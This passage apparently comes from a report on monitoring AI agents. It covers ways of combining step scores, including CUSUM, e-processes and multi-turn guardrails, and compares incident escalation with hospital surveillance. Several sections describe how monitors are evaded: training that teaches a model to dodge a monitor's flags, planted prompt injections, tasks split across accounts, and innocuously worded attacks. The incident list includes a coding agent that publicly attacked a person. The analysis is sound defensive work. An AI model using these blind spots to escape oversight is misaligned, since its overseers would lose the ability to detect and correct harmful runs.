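Closing a user's account may deter an ordinary customer who relies on the service, but it probably does much less to deter a state-backed group that can open more accounts. Employees who deliberately lower severity scores are easier to identify, but harsh penalties might persuade others to stop recording incidents at all. A company could instead have someone outside the team assign the score, and respond to a high score with a quick review before imposing a long pause. But outside reviewers need time to learn how the system works, and reviewing before pausing lets a dangerous run continue for longer.

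To penalise splitting during training, a developer needs a detector for it, and training will then favour whatever forms of splitting the detector misses. One precaution is to keep a second monitor, with different blind spots, that never affects the model's rewards. If the first monitor's flags fall while the second monitor's stay level or rise, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags without behaving better. The developer must also avoid using the second monitor's results to choose which model to release, because that would favour models whose splitting it misses.

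## Adding up small risks within one agent's run

When a monitor scores every step of an agent's run, the company has to decide when the scores warrant human review. A severity gate uses only the highest score. Critics of the gate want the lower scores to count too, but the obvious ways of combining scores also have faults.

### The maximum, the average and the sum

Suppose a monitor scores each step from 0 to 1. Ordinary steps score 0.2, and the gate sends a run to a reviewer if any step reaches 0.8.

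| Run | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 19 ordinary steps and one at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.235 | 4.7 |
| 20 steps at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| 100 ordinary steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20.0 |
| 85 ordinary steps and 15 at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 23.0 |

Scoring a run by its most suspicious step catches a run with one alarming step, but it gives 20 mildly suspicious steps the same score as one. Longer harmless runs are also more likely to be flagged, because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless step has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the review threshold, 18% of harmless 200-step runs will contain at least one that does.

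Averaging the step scores detects the run that stays at 0.4, but a single step at 0.9, or 15 suspicious steps in a long run, barely raises the average. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves a more basic limit. If every step scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether the run has one step or a thousand, so persistence alone can never raise it above a threshold of 0.7, even if later steps are given more weight.

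The sum rises both when suspicious steps persist and when a run is simply longer. In the table, 100 ordinary steps have a sum more than twice that of 20 suspicious ones, so a threshold low enough to catch the suspicious run would also flag every long run.

### Early-warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals have long added up small warning signs. NEWS2, a score widely used in British hospitals, gives a patient up to 3 points for each vital sign, depending on how far it is from normal. A patient might take 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and have a pulse of 100, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a temperature of 38.5°C and an oxygen saturation of 95% (1 point each). No single sign scores the 3 points that would prompt an urgent review, but the total is 6, and a total of 5 or more prompts one.

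NEWS2 adds up scores for a patient's vital signs at one moment, so the total does not grow just because the patient stays longer. An agent monitor could likewise add up different warning signs at a single step.

Evidence is mixed on whether totals beat single-sign triggers. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two in 1,586 emergency patients from the two most urgent triage groups. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

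The full NEWS2 total had an AUC of 0.69 for death, 0.72 for admission to intensive care and 0.76 for critical care in the emergency department. But staff need a yes-or-no trigger, and the single-sign system and every NEWS2 cut-off had AUCs below 0.7 for every outcome. The single-sign system had the strongest link with death (odds ratio 1.69) and critical care in the emergency department (3.27), while a NEWS2 total above 4 had the strongest link with admission to intensive care (2.34).

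Triage staff had already judged all these patients urgent, and many probably had one obviously abnormal sign. Small deviations may be more informative in patients who look well, and those patients would be a closer parallel to an agent's run that never crosses a review threshold.

### A running total of the excess

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids the problem of length by adding up only the excess over a normal level. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for checking the quality of factory output. The running total S starts at 0, and after step t it is

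S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

where x(t) is the score of the step and k is an allowance for normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a level h.

The best allowance follows from a comparison of two explanations. Suppose scores vary in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, around an average of μ₀ in a normal run and μ₁ in a bad one. The evidence that one score provides for a bad run is the logarithm of how much more likely that score is in a bad run than in a normal one:

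evidence = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²) × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2)

The first factor is a constant, so adding up the evidence amounts to adding up x − k, where k is halfway between the two averages. If scores average 0.2 in a normal run and 0.4 in a bad one, k is 0.3.

With h set at 1.0, each step of the bad run adds 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

| Step of the bad run | Score | Gate at 0.8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
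| 1 | 0.4 | No alarm | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | No alarm | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | No alarm | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | No alarm | 1.0, alarm |

The gate never fires, however long the run lasts, but the running total raises an alarm at step 10. Each normal step subtracts 0.1 from the total, which cannot fall below zero. This floor matters when a run turns bad late. After 50 normal steps the total is still 0, so the alarm comes after 10 bad steps. Without the floor, the total would be −5 and the alarm would take 60 bad steps.

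Real scores are noisier. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1), standard approximations give these averages:

| Rule | Steps before a false alarm in a normal run | Steps to detect a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.8 | About 740 | 44 |
| CUSUM with h = 1.0 | About 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM with h = 2.0 | About 140,000 | 20 |

With its threshold h set to 1.0, CUSUM detects the bad run in about a quarter of the time the gate takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. Doubling h makes false alarms about 150 times less frequent but only doubles the detection delay.

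CUSUM should not replace the gate, though. A step with the maximum score of 1.0 adds only 0.7 to the total, so this version would miss a single disastrous action. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting attacks that build up over a conversation, deals with this by converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before adding it. A score of 0.4 becomes −0.4, 0.8 becomes 1.4 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so one near-certain warning can outweigh many mild ones. Just below the alarm level, the system also runs a closer check before deciding.

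### When the step scores contain no signal

CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay for a given false alarm rate, but the proof assumes that scores are independent and that their patterns before and after the change are known. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scores from a language model often depend on what came earlier, and that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift.

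*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a replay in which the best detector noticed only 6.7% of the changes, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. Performance had been declining since the first turn, so the data that defined normal behaviour already included the decline. Even after the researchers removed that background decline, a CUSUM found only six of 18 drifting conversations with one model and one of 18 with another.

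In *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), Corll tested CUSUM on prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page gives an agent instructions that its user never gave. A fixed detector with a gate at 0.50 scored each piece of text. Corll set k at the median score of harmless text, about 0.43. Scores below k added nothing to the total, however many there were, so only text scoring between k and 0.50 could add to it without crossing the gate.

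Corll used an AI model to plant four mild instructions in each of four attack runs, which covered three tasks involving code repositories, and planted four harmless texts in each of six comparison runs. The running total of scores rose more in the attack run in 17 of the 24 possible pairings of an attack run with a harmless one, an AUC of 0.71. The rise in the highest single score had an AUC of 0.42, so the total helped distinguish attack runs from harmless ones and the maximum did not. Corll presents these figures as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than a measure of its strength.

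The method failed when Corll extended it to other actions, such as downloads. The detector gave almost every action a score of about 0.42, harmful or not, and the planted instructions added nothing to the total in all three attack runs. No value of k could separate the attacks from the harmless insertions. Adding up small risks therefore requires a monitor that scores suspicious steps slightly higher than harmless ones, even if no score reaches the gate.

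Corll also warns against treating four models' runs on the same three tasks as 12 independent results. Runs of the same task share its structure, so their results are correlated, much like failures with a common cause.

### Tests that stay valid however long they run

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if a harmless run goes on long enough. A company might prefer a guarantee that at most 1% of harmless runs will ever trigger an alarm, however long they last.

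Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step raises its false alarm rate above the nominal level, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested this on streams of AI evaluation data in which nothing had changed. A test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. An alternative called an e-process did so in 3%. It still detected 97% of real changes in the first dataset and 83% to 100% in the second.

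An e-process resembles a gambler's winnings from betting that a run is not normal. It starts at 1, and every step multiplies it by a number that averages no more than 1 if the run is normal, given everything that has happened so far. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

chance of ever reaching 1/α in a normal run ≤ α

Raising an alarm when the value reaches 100 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, no matter when the watcher stops. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that analysts can multiply such values from different times without losing the guarantee. Ordinary p-values become invalid when the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

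For example, suppose 20% of the steps in a normal run look suspicious, compared with 40% in a bad run. A suspicious step multiplies the total by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and any other step multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In a normal run the average multiplier is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

Seven suspicious steps in a row at the start give 2⁷ = 128, which is above the threshold of 100 and triggers the alarm. A typical bad run mixes the two kinds of step and takes about 44 steps to reach the threshold.

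The guarantee makes the alarm slower if a run turns bad late. After 50 normal steps, the total will typically have shrunk to about 0.01, and it then takes about 88 bad steps to trigger the alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay because its running sum never falls below zero, but it cannot provide the same guarantee.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to the scores that an AI verifier gives to each step of an agent's work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of it with a plain gate. The researchers set the gate's threshold on labelled examples to keep the share of safe sequences that ever triggered it within a chosen limit. The comparison covered step-by-step solutions to maths problems and two sets of harmful exchanges with chatbots.

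The gate did surprisingly well. On average, it flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through. The e-process monitors found more of them but much later, and one version exceeded its false alarm limit on one model when the limit was 5% or 10%.

This result supports the case for gates, but the verifier scored each step using everything up to that point. A gate that scores each action in isolation would not have this advantage.

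The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule for combining them. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that used a dedicated maths checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the model's own confidence caught about half.

### Scoring whole conversations

Some monitors sit between a user and a model and have to decide in milliseconds, which leaves no time to consult another AI model. Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* proposes a formula for them. Software gives each turn a score according to the suspicious phrases it contains, and the whole conversation then scores

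highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (kinds of phrase − 1)

The formula adds a bonus if scores keep rising or the user keeps repeating nearly the same request, and it caps the result at 1. Conversations that reach 0.7 trigger a block. If four turns each score 0.5 with the same kind of phrase, the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and triggers a block, although the average is only 0.5. If only the last of four turns matches and it scores 0.3, the conversation scores about 0.41 and passes.

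Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations (1.2%). But 579 of the attacks were synthetic, built from phrases in a collection of adversarial prompts. In two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous language, the formula caught none of the attacks.

The result may also be optimistic because the final test data may overlap with the data used to tune the formula. Corll describes the two sets as separate, but the chart of the tuning results shows the same number of conversations as the final test and, at the chosen setting, the same scores.

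Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define accumulated risk more generally in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. A conversation shows accumulated risk if it breaks a policy as a whole, each turn alone scores below the threshold, and some score that accounts for the history would cross a threshold. They track how far the conversation has moved from its original topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often.

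They first combined these signals in a simple weighted sum and then trained a small neural network to combine them. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Test data | Weighted sum | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic conversations reworded by an AI model | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Attacks written by people, with real harmless chats | 0.06 | 0.92 |

An AUC of 0.06 means the weighted sum ranked most attacks below most harmless chats. Part of the synthetic data shows how this can happen. The harmless conversations asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software counted the names and places in the answers as disclosures. The attacks were about fictional people and contained fewer recognisable names, so they scored lower, and adding up the scores could not correct this.

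The network did better because it learned how the signals develop together, but it depended heavily on its training data. When Mishra and colleagues left each of the three attack types out of training in turn and tested the network on the missing type, the AUC on the reworded data was 0.91 for one type but 0.16 and 0.08 for the other two.

The network would also perform worse in use than the third row of the table suggests. With its threshold set on synthetic data, it caught only about 21% of the human-written attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the harmless chats. It ranked these conversations well, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

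GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, separated every attack from every harmless conversation in the synthetic tests when it read the full transcript. Mishra and colleagues consider this too slow and costly for routine use, but at their estimate of $0.0003 per conversation, reading 100,000 conversations would cost $30. Agent runs would cost more to read because they are usually much longer than these eight-turn conversations.

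### A limit on harm per run

A company can keep the share of harmful steps below its limit and still have many harmful runs. If each run has 100 steps and one run in five contains a single harmful step, 20% of runs are harmful even though only 0.2% of steps are.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, therefore set the limit on runs. Their monitor stops the agent before the first action that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay n recorded runs and count those in which harm would have occurred before the monitor stopped the agent. They then take the highest threshold that satisfies

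(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of harmful runs that the company will accept. With 492 recorded runs and a limit of 5%, no more than 23 may contain harm. The added 1 makes the rule cautious when data are scarce. A limit of one harmful run in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recorded runs.

The paper tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. It uses 984 recorded runs from each of two models. A monitor with a limit on harmful steps met its target, but in three of the four settings shown in the paper, 13.3% or 22.5% of runs were still harmful, the same as with no monitor. Monitors with a limit on harmful runs kept the average within that limit.

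Strict limits made the monitors stop almost every run, especially with one of the two models. The guarantee also holds only on average and only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, so a particular week could exceed the limit. Software decided which runs were harmful, and nobody has independently checked its errors.

### Ordinary actions with a harmful history

Adding up scores misses some harms because no step gets a raised score. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent sends an auditor raw invoice rows instead of totals, and every step looks ordinary. If the monitor gives each step 0.2, a CUSUM with k at 0.3 stays at zero. It would also stay at zero if the file held only the totals, so it can't distinguish the harmful run from the harmless one.

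Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many harmless runs a monitor must block if they look identical to harmful ones until the final action. Suppose a share p of such runs is harmful. To keep the harmful runs that get through to at most a share α of all runs, the monitor must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones. If half of the runs are harmful and the limit is 5%, it must block at least 90% of the harmless ones.

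*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but in one, an earlier step has made that action a violation, for example because an approval is missing or restricted content has entered a document. A model given only the final action and the policy found 9% of the violations. It found 96% when it was also given the earlier steps and relevant records and worked out the workflow's state from them. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless workflows.

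The 9% is low partly because the researchers chose violations that no single action reveals. The comparison still shows that access to the history was not enough, since a rule-based guard that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the state left 92% of these violations in place.

Cong and colleagues also audited a marketing agent at an online retailer for four weeks. By the conventional measure, 8% of workflows ended in a policy violation, but by the state-based measure, 61% of risky runs still contained one. The two figures have different denominators, and the higher one includes actions that had not yet done any harm. The audit cost about $0.0028 per action, or $28,000 a day for a company whose agents take 10 million actions daily.

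G-CARB does part of this work while giving the scorer less to read, by tracing links between records. When an agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the software looks for a path from a private source to that message and gives the scorer only the records on the path. In constructed examples, this stopped the leaks without blocking unrelated work. On AgentDojo, however, a random selection of the same number of records did about as well, so much of the benefit there came from giving the scorer less to read. The tracing also depends on evidence that the records are linked. When Yu and colleagues removed both the structured links and the matching text, the monitor prevented no more harm than having no monitor at all.

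AI monitors can read the run itself, but their results are uneven. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* that four models judged the activity of computer-using agents with an average accuracy of 77%. Summarising the run in stages improved this by up to 13%. The four models are now well behind the leading ones.

Newer models may still miss how one step relates to the next. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions from L0, no harm, to L6, a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions. L4 covers effects that reach another person or an outside address. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each graded 188 runs and agreed with a rule-based program on 86% to 97% of them, but all three graded every escalating chain as L4 instead of L6.

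This finding rests on only three such chains, and in each the agent was to send information out and then delete something. A deletion is L3 on the scale, below the sending, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the second step was an escalation. The judges were also told to score "the single worst outcome", which may have drawn their attention away from sequences.

### When to intervene

An alarm raised after the data has left the company is too late to prevent the leak. But raising it at the first sign of private data would block a lot of legitimate work, since an agent may need to open personal records to write a report its user has authorised.

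In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) mark three points in each harmful run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. They trained a monitor to let the agent continue before the first point, ask for clarification while an answer could still help, and stop the agent by the last point. An AI model marked these points in the training data.

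They compared the result with other monitors on about 4,000 recorded runs from five benchmarks.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

ShieldAgent missed the fewest harmful runs because it flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones. StepSafe-8B, a small open model, prevented about as much harm as the leading commercial models but interrupted more safe work than the best two of them.

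The researchers could measure the timing of interventions on 1,260 harmful runs. StepSafe first intervened before the last preventable step in 60% of these runs, exactly at that step in 29%, and too late or never in 11%. Gu and colleagues caution that a very early intervention may be a false alarm about something unrelated to the harm. The tests also used recordings, so they cannot show how an agent or its user would respond to a question.

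### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs, of which 10 are bad. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% will flag about 1,000 of the harmless runs. Even if it also catches all 10 bad ones, only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of runs that are bad, r is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and f is the false alarm rate.

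Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain far more bad cases than ordinary traffic does. In Corll's test of *Peak + Accumulation*, about one conversation in 18 was an attack, and 82% of the alarms were real. If only one in 10,000 were an attack, the same formula would produce about nine real alarms and 1,200 false ones per 100,000 conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The next table applies the reported rates of several monitors to 100,000 runs or conversations, 10 of them bad.

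| Monitor | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Corll's formula, mostly synthetic attacks | 9 | 1,200 |
| Trained network of Mishra and colleagues, attacks written by people | 2 | 1,800 |
| State-based auditor of Cong and colleagues | 10 | 6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, as tested by Gu and colleagues | 8 | 11,500 |
| StepSafe-8B | 8 | 25,200 |

The monitors cannot be ranked by these numbers, because each was tested on different data. Some of the harmless cases also closely resembled harmful ones, so the false alarm rates would probably be lower in everyday use. But they would have to be far lower, about 0.01%, for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

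A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose there are 1,010 alarms, ten of them real. If the second check clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 59 alarms remain, nine of them real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. The second check can also discard real cases, as Anthropic's probably did with the deleted cluster jobs.

If only 1% of alarms are real, whether that is good enough depends on what each alarm triggers. If a person spends five minutes reading each one, 1,010 alarms take about 84 hours, and a tired reviewer may miss the ten that matter. Suppose instead that each alarm pauses the run while a stronger model reads the whole transcript. If each pause costs $20 in lost time and each bad run would have cost $10,000, the pauses cost about $20,000 in total and could prevent up to $100,000 in losses.

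## Adding up small incidents across runs, users and companies

A monitor that follows one agent's run will miss a fault that does slight damage in each of ten thousand runs. Medicine has a similar problem, because a single death may look natural even when the number of deaths is suspicious. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in England, murdered at least 215 patients and probably 45 more before his arrest in 1998. Most were older women, and for years nobody in authority saw a pattern in their deaths.

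In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a sequential test, closely related to CUSUM, to the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 or more between 1979 and 1997. The test compared the running total of deaths with the number expected. It would have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the standard of comparison.

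*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) places the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before Shipman's arrest. He had killed about 64 people by then, and nearly 200 of his later victims were still alive. But nobody at the time had the data on individual doctors' death rates needed to run the test.

A later pilot study applied a CUSUM to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, and the chart raised an alarm for Shipman and 11 others. Shipman had about ten more patient deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s and nearly 40 more in 1998 (Thomas, 2003, *Could maths have caught Shipman?*). The other 11 doctors had many patients in care homes, which probably explains their death rates. If the same share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had triggered alarms, investigators would have had to clear about 290 innocent people.

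Each murder would have received the highest severity score if anyone had recognised it as murder. The case is therefore good evidence that totals can expose serious acts disguised as ordinary events, but weaker evidence about harms that really are small.

### Grouping incidents by root cause

An AI company can look for patterns by grouping incidents that share a cause. Staff or software record each incident's probable cause and match the incident with earlier ones from a set period. A reviewer then scores the group as if it were one incident, and the group goes to human review if its score reaches the review threshold.

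For example, a calendar tool might give agents the wrong time zone. Over a month, 180 users miss appointments, and each case scores 2 out of 10, below the review threshold of 5. A reviewer who sees the cases together learns that 30 were medical appointments and scores the group 6. The reviewer has to judge the combined harm because the sum of the individual scores, 360, is meaningless on a 10-point scale. Repairing the calendar tool then stops all the failures.

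Whether repeated incidents reach the review threshold depends on how finely the company divides causes. If staff file the same fault under "missed meeting", "late payment" and "double booking", each group may stay below the threshold. A single "model error" group would always be above it, but staff would learn nothing from that. A fault that appears every seven months will also never form a group if the matching period is six months.

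*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) suggests three broad types of shared cause: technical, capability and contextual. The calendar fault is technical. A capability cause might be a model's new skill at producing realistic faces, and a contextual cause might be people using chatbots during a mental health crisis. The paper proposes different time windows for the three types, which makes sense because engineers can fix a broken tool in a day, while a social problem may develop over years.

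### Tracking a rate against a tolerance

Some incidents have no obvious common cause, but a company can still notice when they become more frequent. It chooses a type of event, measures the normal rate, and sets a tolerance, the level at which someone must investigate. If events are independent and fairly rare, a simple tolerance for a weekly count is

tolerance = normal count + 3 × √(normal count)

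A fleet might complete a million runs a week, and in about 400 of them an agent might use a permission it did not need. Adding three times the square root of 400 to that average gives a tolerance of 460. Chance alone would push the count above 460 about once in 14 years.

When failures share causes, the weekly count varies far more than the formula predicts. If it varies three times as widely, it will exceed 460 in about one week out of six. A company should therefore estimate normal variation from its own history and adjust for the number of runs, because 800 events in two million runs is the same rate as 400 in one million.

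A moving baseline can hide a slow rise. If the count grows by 2% a week, it almost triples in a year, yet each week is only about 5% above the average of the previous four. A tolerance of 15% above that average would never trigger an investigation. The baseline can thus build normalisation of deviance into the software. A fixed baseline avoids this, though staff must update it when the agents' work really changes.

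England has used a system like this on a large scale. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes monthly checks of death rates in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust, the local body that runs one or more hospitals. The threshold allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months for each group at each trust. Across 154 trusts, that implies at most about 19 alerts a year by chance. The system produced 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year, so most reflected a real difference of some kind.

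Poor care did not always explain the difference. Researchers examined 154 alerts that the national regulator had asked trusts to investigate. The trusts found care they could improve in 69% of these cases and errors in how they had recorded diagnoses or treatments in 50%. In 25%, they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Nobody reviewed hospitals without alerts for comparison. The reviews covered a median of 24 patients' notes, and a careful reader of that many notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital.

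The process was also slow. The median delay between crossing the threshold and a letter to the trust was 15 weeks. Investigations that reviewed patients' notes took a median of one year, by which time an AI company would probably have replaced the model. An AI company can collect data much faster than a hospital, but its investigators still need time to find out why a rate has changed.

### Summarising many interactions into patterns

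A rate is useful only if someone has decided what to count. Anthropic has used a more open-ended method, hierarchical summarisation, to monitor computer use, in which Claude operates a computer by reading the screen and clicking. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can see the overall pattern of use and decide which cases to examine more closely.

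A single click on an advertisement is harmless, and so is a single request to open a web page. But a summary of 5,000 interactions from one account might show that the account only clicks on one company's advertisements, which suggests fraud. A model could write this summary in stages. If it first summarized each interaction in 50 words, the summaries would total 250,000 words. If it then condensed every hundred summaries into 200 words, a person would have only 10,000 words to read, and a final summary could fit on a page.

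This method resembles the one Sharma and colleagues used to group conversations in their study of disempowerment, but a summary can also describe a kind of misuse nobody had listed. The method might have helped detect the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers split their work into separate tasks. But a summary of one account's work would have missed the pattern if the attackers had divided those tasks among many accounts.

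Each layer of summary can also drop the detail that matters. If each layer has a 90% chance of keeping it, the detail has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three layers. Summaries tend to keep what is common, so a single stolen password among 5,000 ordinary actions could easily disappear. Companies can reduce this risk by having the model answer fixed questions about every interaction, such as whether the agent used a credential, and by keeping the original records for reviewers to check.

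### Random checks of unreviewed items

All these methods miss items that the monitor misread or that nobody knew to look for. A company can estimate how many remain, and the rate of bad items in the whole log, by having someone carefully read a random sample of the items that no person has reviewed.

A clean sample does not prove that the log is clean. If a share p of the items is bad, the chance that n random items contain none is

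(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of items are bad, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains no bad ones is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in such a sample can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of all items are bad. In a log of 10 million items, that still allows about 10,000 bad ones.

| Clean items in the sample | Upper limit on the rate of bad items | Bad items this allows in 10 million | Reading time at five minutes each |
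|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 25,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item. If reviewers miss half of them, 3,000 apparently clean items only support an upper limit of about 0.2% on the rate of bad items. One person reading a transcript quickly could easily miss more than half.

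Random checks are better at measuring common problems than at finding rare disasters. If the reviewer finds three bad items in 3,000, the best estimate is 10,000 bad items in the full log, with a plausible range from about 2,000 to 29,000. This is enough to show that the company has a substantial problem, and the three examples may reveal its cause. But a random check is very unlikely to catch the one transcript in 10 million that describes a planned attack.

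If a company samples 3,000 items a week for a year and finds no problems, the limit falls to about 0.002%, provided the agents and their work haven't changed. The company could also sample more heavily where it expects trouble, such as just below the threshold or among agents with access to customer data, and weight the results to estimate the overall rate. It should still sample some items from everywhere else, because its expectations may be wrong.

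### A stress test with ten incidents

Governments face a similar problem when they decide which AI incidents deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues built eight criteria and applied them to ten documented incidents to determine whether each needed international coordination (escalate), a warning or some support (alert), or no international response (discard).

An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as military use. The third criterion requires immediate escalation for a short list of events, even if nobody has been harmed: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The assessor then rates the type of harm and its severity, which must reach level 4 out of 5, and considers whether the harm is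 spreading across borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexual deepfakes on a mass scale | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
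| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot may have involved AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

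Grouping incidents changed the result for deepfakes and psychological harm. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues say a single image might score 2 or 3, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. The psychological case drew on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. A single conversation would have scored too low to escalate, but the assessors escalated the conversations as a group.

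The severity scale supported these decisions less than the final results suggest. Under its quantified descriptions, neither group reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining those scores. Grouping prompted a second review of both cases, but the decision to escalate seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the total harm. A rule that treats several 3s as a 4 would fix this gap, though assessors could then inflate a score by describing one harm in three ways.

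Whether each deepfake was a minor harm is also debatable. A sexual image of a child seriously harms that child even if nobody makes another. Gomez and colleagues propose raising severity scores when the people affected are vulnerable, which might have escalated some of these images without grouping them. This would suit defenders of severity gates, who want to improve the scores before adding them up.

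The two alerts involved real but limited harm. Security researchers got into the Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The incident scored 2 or 3 for harm, and the criterion for near misses produced the alert. More troubling, the framework discarded the school shooting case because AI had not caused the attack, even though OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations. Criteria for AI incidents can therefore miss a failure to act on a warning.

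Ten incidents chosen by the framework's designers cannot establish how well it works. Other assessors might have scored them differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. All ten were also notable enough to attract attention, so the test cannot show how often the framework raises false alarms. Measuring that would require applying the criteria to thousands of ordinary complaints and counting the groups escalated without good reason.

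### Standing conditions

The harm to the 500,000 ChatGPT users is an example of a standing condition. It has no clear start or end, and it affects people in many countries at once. A rule requiring escalation of any harm that crosses borders would always be triggered, and officials would soon ignore it. If they chose not to apply the rule, they would have no way to respond to the harm.

It is also hard to establish cause. Many people with psychosis use ChatGPT, so the 0.07% does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse. Nobody can usually say what would have happened without a particular conversation. A change in the rate can be more informative. If the share of users with these signs rises just after a company releases a new model and falls when it withdraws the model, the model is a likely cause.

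Gomez and colleagues recommend setting tolerances, as banks already do for fraud losses. Developers would first agree on common definitions of harm, since OpenAI's mental health categories and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap but don't match. They would then measure rates continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do now. Finally, someone would set the thresholds that require a report, such as a sudden spike or a sustained rise.

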